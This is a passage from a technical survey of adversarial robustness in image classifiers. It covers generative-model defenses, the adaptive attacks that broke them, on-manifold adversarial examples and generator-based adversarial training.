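| L0, 12 pixels | 9 / 19% | 4 / 0% | 22 / 78% | 36 / 82% |

All four classifiers labeled about 99% of clean digits correctly. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained against L-infinity attacks did worse than the ordinary network when the attacker could change a few pixels completely. Its 35% accuracy under L2 attacks is mainly due to the Boundary Attack, which uses only the labels the network outputs. Its accuracy was at least 88% under gradient-based L2 attacks.

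No single version of Analysis by Synthesis was robust in all three norms. The plain version kept only 8% accuracy under L-infinity, although that budget is generous, allowing an L2 change of up to 8.4. Much of the binary version's 77% accuracy comes from rounding, which erases small changes to black or white pixels. An ordinary network with the same rounding kept 64%.

### A lower bound on robustness

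Because the score depends on distances, Schott and colleagues could also estimate how far an attacker must move an image to change its label. Suppose the model for 7s can produce an image at distance 2 from the input, and no other model can get closer than 4. An attack of L2 size $\epsilon$ can raise the first distance to at most $2 + \epsilon$ and lower the second to at least $4 - \epsilon$, so the label stays the same as long as $\epsilon$ is below 1. The actual bound also accounts for the penalty on unusual codes.

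The bound averaged 0.690 over the MNIST test set, compared with 0.48 for an earlier guarantee from another group. It is not strictly proven, because it would be too high if the search missed the closest image that a wrong class can produce. Schott and colleagues think this rarely matters, since the space of codes is small and smooth.

### What the inversion attack found

To attack their own method, Analysis by Synthesis, Schott and colleagues moved the image in small steps toward the best reconstruction from a wrong class. Chen and colleagues compared this attack with their inversion attack, which differentiates through the last few steps of the search. The table shows the average L2 change each attack needed to make Analysis by Synthesis confuse 3s and 5s, with pixel values from −1 to 1.

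| Length of the latent code | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion attack | 4.85 | 4.14 | 3.90 |
| Schott and colleagues' attack | 6.16 | 5.65 | 5.34 |

The inversion attack succeeded with changes 21% to 27% smaller. The MNIST results above are not necessarily too high by the same amount, because Schott and colleagues combined many attacks, which had already lowered the median from 2.7 for their own attack to 2.3.

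Longer codes made the defense weaker. The VAE trained on 3s could not reproduce a 5 with 8 numbers per code, but it could with 32. Once a model can produce images of other classes, a good match is only weak evidence of the input's class. Restricting the search to codes that are common in the training data did not help significantly. Chen and colleagues still rate the method's robustness as comparable to adversarial training.

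This makes it hard to extend the method to photographs, which need more powerful generative models than digits do. In a preliminary test by Schott and colleagues, Analysis by Synthesis classified only 54% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly.

### A faster generative classifier, and its failure

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, avoided Defense-GAN's long search by using an encoder that proposes ten random codes for each class. One decoder turns each code back into an image, and another turns it into a label. The class score combines how well the image matches the input, how well the label matches the class, and how probable the code is. For ten-class CIFAR-10, they used internal features from a pretrained VGG network instead of pixels and reached about 90% accuracy on clean images. A detector rejects images whose class probabilities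 look unusual.

Li and colleagues reported that these classifiers were generally more robust than ordinary ones, but their own results on MNIST were weaker. At budgets up to 0.3, their best design had 30.8% accuracy against PGD and 5.0% against a version of PGD with momentum. They concluded that gradient obfuscation was unlikely because transfer attacks and SPSA, which estimates gradients from outputs, were less effective than attacks with exact gradients.

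Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, noticed that even attacks with unreasonably large budgets had failed to bring accuracy to zero, which was a different warning sign. When they tried a few thousand random changes per digit, MNIST accuracy dropped below 50%. This happened because the random codes made the classifier mislabel an unchanged test digit 5% to 10% of the time. At those rates, submitting the same clean digit ten times gives at least one wrong label 40% to 65% of the time.

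They then compared the parts of the score and found that only the label decoder's loss differed much between classes. How well a class explained the image, the supposed source of robustness, hardly affected the result. They ran PGD on the label loss alone, averaging it over 100 codes instead of 10. This cut accuracy below 5% on both MNIST (at a budget of 0.3) and CIFAR-10 (at 8/255).

The detector caught 20% of these images on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. To evade it as well on CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues picked a clean image $x_t$ from another class and minimized

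$$\|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

where $\Phi$ stands for the VGG features. Everything after the VGG network then receives nearly the same input as for a normal image of the wrong class. The attack succeeded every time. On MNIST, each adversarial image fooled the classifier and detector together about 90% of the time, and the success rate reached 100% once they fixed the random draws.

Tramèr and colleagues left open whether their attacks work on Analysis by Synthesis. It has no label decoder and does not average over random codes, so it lacks the two weaknesses that helped the attacks most here.

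### Projection methods in 2025 and 2026

*MANI-Pure* (2025), which proposes a diffusion-based purifier, attributes the decline of GAN purifiers to their limited image quality and weakness against adaptive attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) instead uses image compression with realistic reconstructions, which it treats as a projection onto natural images, and tests this defense with PGD attacks adapted to it.

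Plain JPEG compression offers much less protection. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested it on web-shop pages that AI agents read. Accuracy with JPEG was 40.0% against an attacker unaware of the compression and 8.3% against one who used BPDA to account for it. Adding random noise instead gave 39.6% and 12.1%.

Hoang and colleagues removed the randomness from purification in PurSAMERE, the 2026 method that kept 67.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 200 steps of BPDA. It adds noise $\xi$ of strength $\sigma$ to an image, removes the noise with a denoiser $D$, and measures how far the result is from the image:

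$$R(x; \sigma) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}_\xi \,\|x - D(x + \sigma \xi)\|_2^2.$$

PurSAMERE uses MagNet's reconstruction error, averaged over noisy copies of the image. MagNet rejects images with a large error, while PurSAMERE changes the image to reduce this average, staying within an L2 distance of 3 from the input.

For weak noise, $R$ is small where the log-density has little slope and curves downward, as it does at a peak. Yoon and colleagues' purifier, which climbs the density, can stop at a saddle point as well as at a peak. Errors in the trained denoiser can create false minima of $R$, which Hoang and colleagues expect to be narrow. Their method therefore takes each step using the gradient from a nearby point where $R$ is higher, which favors broad minima.

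PurSAMERE takes 232 steps with four noise samples each, and always uses the same samples. An attacker who knows them can predict the purified image exactly, without averaging over randomness. Against a 200-step BPDA attack on 1,000 images, accuracy was 63.9% at an L2 budget of 1 and 66.9% at an L1 budget of 12. Hoang and colleagues also retrained the classifier on purified images, so the purifier may not account for all of this accuracy.

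The attacker in these tests knows everything about the defense but uses only a crude estimate of its gradient. BPDA assumes that a purifier barely changes its input. That is reasonable for JPEG compression, but PurSAMERE may move an image by an L2 distance of up to 3, while an L-infinity attack with a budget of 8/255 can move it by at most 1.74. Tests with BPDA had also greatly overestimated the robustness of FlowPure.

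Hoang and colleagues chose BPDA because clipping and repeated optimization make the purifier hard to differentiate. But clipping has a derivative almost everywhere, and they don't report testing two other options open to an attacker, which are using SPSA or differentiating through only the last few steps, as the inversion attack does.

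## Misclassified inputs that lie on the data manifold

Projection defenses assume that an attack moves an image off the data manifold and that the classifier is right about images on it. The second assumption failed for Defense-GAN, whose generator can produce misclassified digits. That result concerns one trained generator and doesn't show whether real digits have the same problem. Papers on the subject often merge three claims:

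1. A classifier gets some images on the true data manifold wrong.
2. A classifier gets some images in a trained generator's range wrong.
3. Most attacks move an image off the manifold.

All three can be true at once, but each needs different evidence. A better generator might remove the errors in a generator's range, but even a perfect generative model would not protect against errors on the true manifold. Such errors exist in a weak sense, because every ordinary test error is one, though MagNet's definition of an adversarial example excludes them. It is harder to establish whether they lie so close to correctly classified images that an attacker can reach them with a small change.

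### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied artificial data whose manifold they knew exactly. They drew random points from two spheres in 500 dimensions with the same center and radii 1 and 1.3, and trained networks to tell which sphere a point came from. A point is on the manifold if its distance from their center is exactly 1 or 1.3.

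One network, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, was trained on 50 million points. It then made no errors on 20 million new ones, which puts its error rate below about 1 in 7 million with 95% confidence. A PGD attack then searched for errors, rescaling the point to its original length after every step. This keeps the point on the sphere, so its true label cannot change.

The nearest error PGD found was on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the outer sphere is 0.3 away, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere was 1.25 apart. PGD may miss the nearest error, so the true average could be smaller. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

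A simpler network shows how a classifier can pass 20 million tests and still be badly wrong. Its hidden units square their inputs, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. With suitably rotated axes, it computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2$$

and answers "outer sphere" if the sum exceeds 1. It makes no errors only if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points, yet most of its coefficients were outside this range. (The text of the paper puts the number at 325 of 500, a figure caption at 394.)

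Suppose half the coefficients are 1.2 and the other half 0.4, so that all 500 are wrong. A random point spreads its length over all the axes, so the sum is near 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one. Both are about eight standard deviations from 1, so random testing would almost never find an error. But a point on the inner sphere that lies on an axis with coefficient 1.2 gives a sum of 1.2 and gets the wrong label.

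### Why rare errors can be close to almost every point

Gilmer and colleagues proved that this closeness follows from the geometry of the sphere. Let $E$ be the set of points on the inner sphere that a model gets wrong, $p \geq 0.5$ its accuracy there, and $n$ the number of dimensions. The average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error satisfies

$$d(E) \leq O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

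where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the same inverse normal function as in randomized smoothing. The $O$ allows for a constant factor, but the formula closely matched their simulations without one. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, it gives 2.33 / 22.4, or about 0.10. A typical point is then three times closer to an error than to the other sphere.

The proof uses a known result that, of all error sets of a given size on a sphere, the one farthest on average from the sphere's points is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. On a unit sphere in three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the area begins at a height of 0.98, near the pole. In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of only about 0.045, so almost the whole sphere lies close to the equator. A cap with 1% of the area then begins 2.33 standard deviations up, at a height of 0.10. Any other error set of the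 same size is at least as close on average.

The theorem holds for any model. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, and the average distances came close to the limit for each network's error rate. The limit rises very slowly as accuracy improves, doubling from 0.10 to 0.21 only when the error rate falls from 1% to about 1 in 600,000.

### How far the spheres resemble images

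The spheres show that a very accurate classifier can have errors on the true manifold close to typical points. They are a poor test of whether attacks leave the manifold, because a sphere in 500 dimensions itself has 499, and a point can leave it only by moving inward or outward. ImageNet photographs, by contrast, have an estimated 26 to 43 dimensions in a space of 150,528 pixel values. If the formula held for a sphere with 43 dimensions, 99% accuracy would allow an average distance to the nearest error of up to 0.35 times the radius, compared with 0.10 for the sphere in 500 dimensions.

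Gilmer and colleagues checked how well the bound carries over to MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors by cutting off 1% of the digits along the direction in which digits vary most. The average L2 distance to this set was 6.59, compared with 1.3 to the errors of a real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%. In principle, a classifier with about the same error rate could be five times as robust, so the kind of geometry that explains the spheres does not explain why MNIST classifiers are this fragile.

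The theorem only describes how close errors on the spheres are if there are any, and a classifier can avoid them. With unlimited training data, the ellipsoid network ended up with every coefficient in the right range. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a modest amount of data is enough for a near-perfect classifier, even under attack, if the method uses distances between points. Two random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius $r$ are almost always about $r\sqrt{2}$ apart, which is 1.41 on the inner sphere and 1.84 on the outer one. A point on one sphere is about 1.64 from a point on the other. A method can use these distances to tell the spheres apart, although a nearest-neighbor classifier fails because outer points are closer to inner points than to each other.

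*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) tested this kind of theory on photographs at several resolutions. The assumptions behind the impossibility theorems did not hold, because real classes occupy small, localized regions. Attacks still needed less distortion at higher resolution. On one dataset, the mean squared change needed for an untargeted attack fell from 0.00067 at the lowest resolution (64) to 0.000043 at the highest (400), so the typical change to a pixel value became about four times smaller. The study does not establish whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data or the networks.

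### Letters made by a known process

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset called FONTS to get a known manifold that looked more like images. It contains the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. The process that generates the images is differentiable, so gradients can pass from an image back to the settings that produced it. For real data, they trained a separate generative model, combining a VAE and a GAN, on each class.

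They define an on-manifold adversarial example as a changed image $\tilde{x}$ on the manifold that the classifier mislabels although the original label $y$ is still the most probable one under the true data distribution:

$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \ \text{ for every } y' \neq y.$$

The second condition matters because moving along the manifold can turn a 5 into a 6, and the classifier's prediction should then change. Nobody knows these probabilities for real images, so Stutz and colleagues relied on each class's own decoder to preserve the label.

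Their attack takes the image's latent code $z$ and looks for a small change $\zeta$ to it:

$$\max_{\zeta} \ L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z + \zeta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \leq 0.3.$$

The attack found errors on every dataset, though they were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. On FONTS, the attack moved or distorted letters in ways the data allowed, so these errors are on the true manifold. On handwritten characters, it made changes such as removing the tail of an 8. These images are in the range of a trained decoder, and Stutz and colleagues concede that such images do not always belong to the true manifold. One "A" from a learned model of FONTS had an irregular shape that the process used to create FONTS would not produce. On CelebA, most of the faces were unrealistic.

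They also measured how far ordinary PGD images were from the manifold. On FONTS, projecting an attacked letter onto the manifold almost always returned the original test image, so the attack had moved the image nearly perpendicular to the manifold. This is the best direct evidence that ordinary attacks leave a known manifold, and recovering the original image is what a projection defense is meant to do. But this projection held the font and class at their true values, which a defender does not know.

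On EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, they approximated the manifold around each image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbors. The attack perturbations were nearly perpendicular to this space too. However, random noise would also have about 97% of its length outside the space, because the space has only 50 dimensions and the images have 784 pixels.

### Is on-manifold robustness just generalization?

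Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalization errors, because they can occur under the data distribution. They trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training data, both test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell. The two were closely related on FONTS and EMNIST and less so on Fashion-MNIST, where the decoders' images differed more from real misclassified images. The success rate of ordinary attacks, which produce examples off the manifold, barely changed as test error fell.

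A low test error does not guarantee on-manifold robustness. The network trained on spheres made no mistakes on 20 million test points but still had errors near typical points. Test error measures how common errors are, and even rare errors can lie close enough to an input for an attacker to use one. On FONTS, a letter in a given font varies in only six ways, so test images probably cover the possibilities far better than 20 million points cover a 499-dimensional sphere.

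### How strongly attacks prefer to leave

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, explain adversarial examples by the manifold's codimension, the number of directions that lead off it. To resist every attack of size $\epsilon$, a classifier must be correct throughout a tube of radius $\epsilon$ around the manifold. The tube has as many dimensions as the whole space, even if the manifold has only a few, so a classifier can be correct everywhere on the manifold and wrong in much of the tube. They criticize the sphere experiments for sampling the manifold too thinly, and they attribute the errors found on the manifold to this.

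In their own tests, they sampled the manifold densely. The data lay on two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, and they added up to 499 dimensions in which the data did not vary. Robustness fell steadily as they added dimensions. They then measured how many FGSM perturbations pointed within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle. The last column gives the share of random directions that would do so.

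| Codimension | FGSM | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At low codimension, the attack leaves the manifold clearly more often than chance, although with two circles the other class also lies in that direction. At high codimension, almost any direction leads off the manifold, and the attack leaves it slightly less often than chance. The finding that attacks leave the manifold is therefore correct, but it provides little information about the classifier for low-dimensional data in a very high-dimensional space.

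Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that training first moves the decision boundary very close to the image manifold, then forms shallow dimples in the boundary that put each training image on the correct side. The boundary would therefore always be a short distance off the manifold, and an attack would cross it by leaving the manifold at roughly a right angle. This would also explain why perturbations look like noise rather than the target class. In small simulations with data on a line or plane, the boundary behaved this way.

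For real images, they used autoencoders to estimate the local directions of the manifold, then ran PGD with each step restricted either to those directions or to the remaining ones. The table compares the L2 distances these attacks needed with the distance unrestricted PGD needed. The last column gives the ratio expected for an on-manifold attack if the classifier were nearly linear and its gradient pointed in a random direction. A random gradient has about $\sqrt{k/n}$ of its length in $k$ out of $n$ dimensions, so an attack restricted to those $k$ dimensions has to go $\sqrt{n/k}$ times as far.

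| Dataset | Pixel values $n$ | Manifold dimensions $k$ | Off-manifold attack | On-manifold attack | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 1.03 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 1.01 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet (two classes) | 150,528 | 3,584 | 1.02 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Keeping an attack off the manifold barely increases the distance it must travel, while keeping it on the manifold makes that distance several times as long. But only on CIFAR-10 was the on-manifold attack harder than expected by chance. Shamir and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the directions of ordinary adversarial perturbations with random noise. The perturbations pointed off the manifold more than the noise did on CIFAR-10, but less on the other two datasets. These measurements fit the dimpled manifold model, but they also fit a classifier whose gradient does not depend on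 the manifold.

If these autoencoders described the manifold correctly, a perfect projection would force an attacker to make changes about four to six times as large, but those changes could still be invisible. On CIFAR-10, the on-manifold attack needed an average L2 change of 1.87, slightly more than the 1.74 that an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows. On ImageNet it needed 0.85, which is about half a level out of 255 when spread evenly over the image. Shamir and colleagues note that changes of this size are too small to see.

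The autoencoders were crude, however. Their CIFAR-10 reconstructions were an average L2 distance of 7.88 from the originals, about 26 times the size of an ordinary attack, so the estimated directions may be quite inaccurate. No one checked whether the on-manifold images still matched their original labels, either. On MNIST, one such attack made a 7 look more like a 9 by adding a circle at the top, and if the circle were complete enough, "9" would be the correct label.

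Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, proved part of the geometric account for two-layer networks by showing that a larger gap between the number of pixels and the dimension of the data makes them more vulnerable to off-manifold changes but does not affect their accuracy on the data. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) finds that on-manifold attacks are powerful too, and that ordinary adversarial training does little to address them because it concentrates on off-manifold directions.

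### Recent measurements

Work from 2025 and 2026 with newer models mostly supports the claim that ordinary attacks move inputs off the data manifold. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) found that more strongly attacked images had a longer score vector, which is a diffusion model's estimate of the gradient of the log-density. The paper interprets this as greater distance from regions of high density. *GeoDetect* (2026) studied vision-language models, which represent pictures and text as vectors in a shared space. Attacks shifted an image's vector toward directions that are rare among clean images. This shift is in the model's internal representation, so it doesn't show that the pixels left the image manifold.

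Attackers can also keep their inputs closer to the data manifold. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) argues that transfer attacks often fail because they drift off the manifold into regions where only the attacked network is wrong. Its method uses a generative model or a similar operator during the attack to pull the image back toward clean data, while keeping it within the usual perturbation budget. Ordinary attacks thus leave the manifold partly because methods such as PGD do nothing to keep them on it.

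For photographs, all of these tests approximate the manifold, because the true one is unknown. Recent work also uses "manifold" in a second sense. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as all the inputs that the network assigns to that class with high confidence, usually above 90%. By that definition, a picture of a frog that a network confidently classifies as a ship is on the network's ship manifold, however far it is from any real picture of a ship.

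### Images generated from scratch

An attacker who can choose the whole image doesn't need to start from a real one. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) defined an unrestricted adversarial example as an image that people classify correctly and the classifier does not, however far it is from any other image. Three of them had also helped invent PixelDefend, which relies on misclassified images being improbable under a generative model.

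Their generator $G(z, y)$ takes a latent code and a class label, and an extra network $c$ that trained with it predicts the class of its images. To make an image of class $y_s$ that the attacked classifier $f$ labels $y_t$, they start from a random code $z^0$ with $m$ entries and minimize

$$-\log f\big(y_t \mid G(z, y_s)\big) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\ 0\big) - \lambda_2 \log c\big(y_s \mid G(z, y_s)\big).$$

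The first term rewards the wrong label. The second keeps the code near its starting point, since otherwise the search might return the same image every time. The third keeps $c$ classifying the image as the intended class.

The attackers couldn't assume that an image still showed the intended class, so they had five paid workers label each one. Workers could also reject an image as not a valid digit or face, and the majority decided the outcome. On real MNIST digits, the majority agreed with the official label 99.6% of the time.

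Song and colleagues first attacked two MNIST classifiers that were certified against small perturbations. They generated 1,000 images per digit, all of which the classifier got wrong, and counted an attack as successful if crowd workers saw the intended digit. The attack succeeded for 86.6% of the images against one classifier and 88.8% against the other. For attacks that change each pixel by at most 0.1, the certificates cap the success rate at 35.0% and 5.8%, respectively. Song and colleagues point out that the certificates remain valid because they cover only small changes to existing digits.

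Adversarially trained classifiers did no better. Targeted attacks succeeded 85.2% of the time on MNIST, 84.2% on house numbers and 91.1% on faces classified by gender. PGD with a small budget had succeeded 10.4%, 59.9% and 20.5% of the time on the same datasets, even though any wrong label counted as a success.

These results establish that a generator's range contains images that people can tell are misclassified, but they are weaker evidence that the true data manifold does too. Workers shown a generated digit next to a real one picked out the generated one 77% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so many of the generated images differed visibly from real digits. Song and colleagues themselves attribute the errors to the classifier's weakness on data distributed differently from its training set.

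Other classifiers also got most of these images right. On the digits that fooled Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, the same architecture without adversarial training was 95.1% accurate, and a ResNet was 92.7% accurate. These networks scored above 99% on real digits, so the generated ones were somewhat harder, but most of the errors were specific to the network under attack. Adding optimized noise to the generated digits generally made them fool other classifiers more often, and cut one certified classifier's accuracy on them from 84.3% to 63.0%.

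### Natural adversarial examples

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, had earlier used a GAN to find errors near a given image. A second network, the inverter $I$, estimates the latent code of the image $x$. The attack then looks for the nearest code whose image gets a different label:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde{z}} \|\tilde{z} - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(\tilde{z})) \neq f(x).$$

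The search tries thousands of random codes close to $I(x)$ and widens its range until one of them changes the label. It needs no gradients, so it also works on classifiers that have none, such as random forests.

The resulting changes are easy to interpret. For example, fading the vertical stroke of a 5 made one network classify it as a 3. More accurate classifiers generally required larger changes to the code. On MNIST, the average change was 1.24 for a random forest with 90.5% accuracy and 1.61 for a network with 98.7% accuracy. The same relationship held across 80 classifiers, which supports Stutz and colleagues' link between on-manifold robustness and generalization.

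But the definition requires only that the classifier's prediction change, not that the new prediction be wrong. Zhao and colleagues assume that small changes preserve the true class, and acknowledge that larger ones sometimes don't. In one example, the attack altered a picture of a church by turning a tree into a tower, so "tower" may have been a reasonable label. In a small pilot study with 20 digits, people judged the images that changed the random forest's prediction to look handwritten 88% of the time, but only 71% for images that changed the more accurate network's prediction. Participants were not asked which digit they saw. So although some of these images are misclassified inputs in a generator's range, others may be classified correctly.

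Later versions replace the GAN or the search. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) uses evolutionary search to improve a population of GAN latent codes, which also needs no gradients. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) steers a diffusion model's denoising steps toward images that the classifier gets wrong, while adding visual features from a reference picture.

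Better generators make such images more realistic, but whether an image counts as an error still depends on what people see in it. *SCOOTER* (2025), which proposes a standard procedure for human evaluation, found that many papers on unrestricted attacks do not assess image quality, and that others use only automatic measures that predict human perception poorly. It argues that even the studies that asked people did not adequately test whether the attacks were imperceptible.

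## Training the classifier on adversarial images made by a generator

A generator that cleans inputs is part of the system an attacker can target. If the defender uses the generator only during training, the deployed system is an ordinary network with no search or projection to exploit. Training on a bad generated image may introduce errors into the classifier, but the image can't replace a user's picture. PGD also works as intended on such a network, so robustness measured with it is easier to trust.

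The usual starting point is adversarial training, in which two players pull the same loss in opposite directions:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big).$$

The inner player looks for the change $\delta$ that most increases the current classifier's loss, usually with PGD. The outer player then adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the classifier labels the attacked images correctly. The two alternate throughout training because attacks on earlier weights soon stop working. With the usual ten PGD steps, each round takes nine times as much computation as a round of ordinary training, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

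This method tends to overfit. When Jalal and colleagues trained on MNIST with an L2 budget of 1.5, the network eventually classified every attacked training digit correctly, but its accuracy on attacked test digits stalled at about 90%. A generator can supply images that aren't in the training set.

### Training on pairs of latent codes

In their Robust Manifold Defense, the inner player runs the overpowered attack, the latent search that Jalal and colleagues also adapted to break Defense-GAN. It looks for two codes whose images are close together but get different outputs from the classifier $C_\theta$:

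$$\min_\theta \ \mu \max_{\|G(z) - G(z')\|_2 \le 2\eta + 2\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(C_\theta(G(z)), C_\theta(G(z'))\big) + (1-\mu)\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, C_\theta(x_i)\big).$$

The second term is the ordinary loss on labeled training images, and $\mu$ sets the balance between the two terms. The distance limit follows from the triangle inequality, as it does for the attack. Here $\eta$ is the largest distance from a real image to the generator's range, so an attacked image can be up to $\eta + \epsilon$ away from that range.

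Jalal and colleagues expected this search to be easier than one over pixels because a code has far fewer entries than an image. The closer the inner search gets to the true maximum, the harder the examples the classifier learns from. Searching for pairs in pixel space would be pointless because nearly all combinations of pixels are meaningless.

The method needs a generator that covers real data well. With a poor one, $\eta$ has to be large, and the classifier learns to give the same answer to images that really differ. Jalal and colleagues warn that this could make the classifier less robust on real images. Even with a perfect generator, the classifier would sometimes learn to give different images the same answer, because the first term uses no labels and so also penalizes it for telling apart a 4 and a 9 that lie within the limit.

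They also argue that if the generator's range contains no adversarial pairs, there are none near real images either. This holds if the system classifies each image's projection onto that range, but here the classifier labels the attacked image itself. As in the two-dimensional example, a classifier can be right on all clean data and still change its label after a small step off the manifold, and training only on the manifold would not correct this.

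Jalal and colleagues combined the two kinds of training. They started with an MNIST network that had already undergone ordinary adversarial training. They then found 50 pairs, took one gradient step to bring the network's outputs on each pair closer together, and returned to ordinary adversarial training for five passes through the data. They repeated this cycle about ten times. The table gives percent accuracy on test digits attacked with 40 PGD steps. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images.

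| L2 budget | Mądry and colleagues' method | TRADES | With latent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.93 | 91.88 | 96.26 |
| 2.5 | 76.09 | 69.59 | 95.21 |

The pairs made a surprisingly large difference, given that ten rounds use only about 500 pairs and ten gradient steps, each with its loss scaled down by a factor of 100. Using the pairs more often could make the network fit the generator's artifacts and end up guessing at random. Jalal and colleagues suggest that the pairs move the network away from a mediocre solution, so that further training finds a better one. A small random change to the weights might do the same, but they report no such comparison.

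The 96.26% was also measured only against PGD. In Schott and colleagues' L2 tests, the Boundary Attack, which needs no gradients, was far more effective against an adversarially trained network than gradient-based attacks were. The new network lost only one point of accuracy when the perturbation budget rose from 1.5 to 2.5, which is another reason to test it with an attack that doesn't use gradients.

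On CelebA faces, the latent search initially found pairs within the distance limit that got different labels 57% of the time. Training against such pairs reduced this to 22%, while accuracy on clean faces stayed at 97%. The paper's PGD tests on CelebA kept a projection step in front of the classifier, so they don't show how robust the trained classifier is by itself. With that step in place, accuracy at a budget of 0.05 rose from 70% to 84%.

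### Training on latent attacks that keep the label

For on-manifold adversarial training, Stutz and colleagues ran their latent-code attack on the training images and trained the classifier to give each decoded result its original label. This mainly improved accuracy on clean images. On FONTS, where the true manifold is known, the gain was large, especially with few training images. It was substantial on EMNIST but mostly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, whose manifold the generative models approximated less well. Robustness to ordinary pixel attacks did not change, as the two-dimensional example would suggest.

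The gain also depended on having a separate decoder for each class. With a single decoder for all classes, the attack crossed real class boundaries too often, and clean accuracy fell slightly below that of ordinary training. On Fashion-MNIST, Stutz and colleagues recovered the gain without a generator by letting the attacker shift, shear, scale and rotate the training images, which worked better than applying the same transformations at random.

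Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, tried both kinds of attack on more varied pictures. They picked 69,480 training and 7,200 test photographs from ImageNet, sorted into ten broad classes, and trained a StyleGAN, a type of GAN, on the training photographs. They then replaced every photograph with the closest match they could find in the generator's range, so every image in the resulting dataset, OM-ImageNet, lies exactly on a known manifold. This avoids the question of how well the generator covers the data.

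Their dual manifold adversarial training adds the two inner problems together. With $g$ for the generator, $w_i$ for the code of image $i$ and $\lambda$ for the change to that code, it minimizes

$$\sum_i \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty < \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(g(w_i) + \delta), y_i\big) + \max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty < \eta} L\big(f_\theta(g(w_i + \lambda)), y_i\big)\Big].$$

The pixel budget $\epsilon$ was 4/255 and the latent budget $\eta$ was 0.02. The table shows accuracy in percent under 50-step PGD attacks, and under an attack that adds artificial fog, which none of the networks had trained on. The last two columns use the original photographs, which do not necessarily lie on the generator's manifold.

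| Training | Clean | Pixel attack | Latent attack | Fog | Original photos: clean | Original photos: pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 67.2 | 0.0 |
| Pixel attacks | 73.3 | 38.9 | 7.2 | 19.8 | 71.1 | 37.3 |
| Latent attacks | 78.1 | 0.3 | 27.5 | 22.4 | 73.9 | 0.4 |
| Both | 78.0 | 37.9 | 20.5 | 31.8 | 74.7 | 34.6 |

Training on pixel attacks gives little protection against latent attacks, and training on latent attacks gives almost none against pixel attacks. A better generator would not have helped, because the manifold is known exactly.

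Compared with training on pixel attacks alone, training on both pixel attacks and generator-made adversarial images lowered accuracy under pixel attacks by one point on OM-ImageNet and almost three points on the original photographs, but raised clean accuracy. It also improved accuracy on all seven unfamiliar attacks that Lin and colleagues tried, by between 1 and 12 points. The tradeoff was worse with the TRADES loss, where accuracy under pixel attacks fell from 46.1% to 42.6% and two of the six unfamiliar attacks tested did slightly more damage than with pixel-only training.

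### Generated images as extra data

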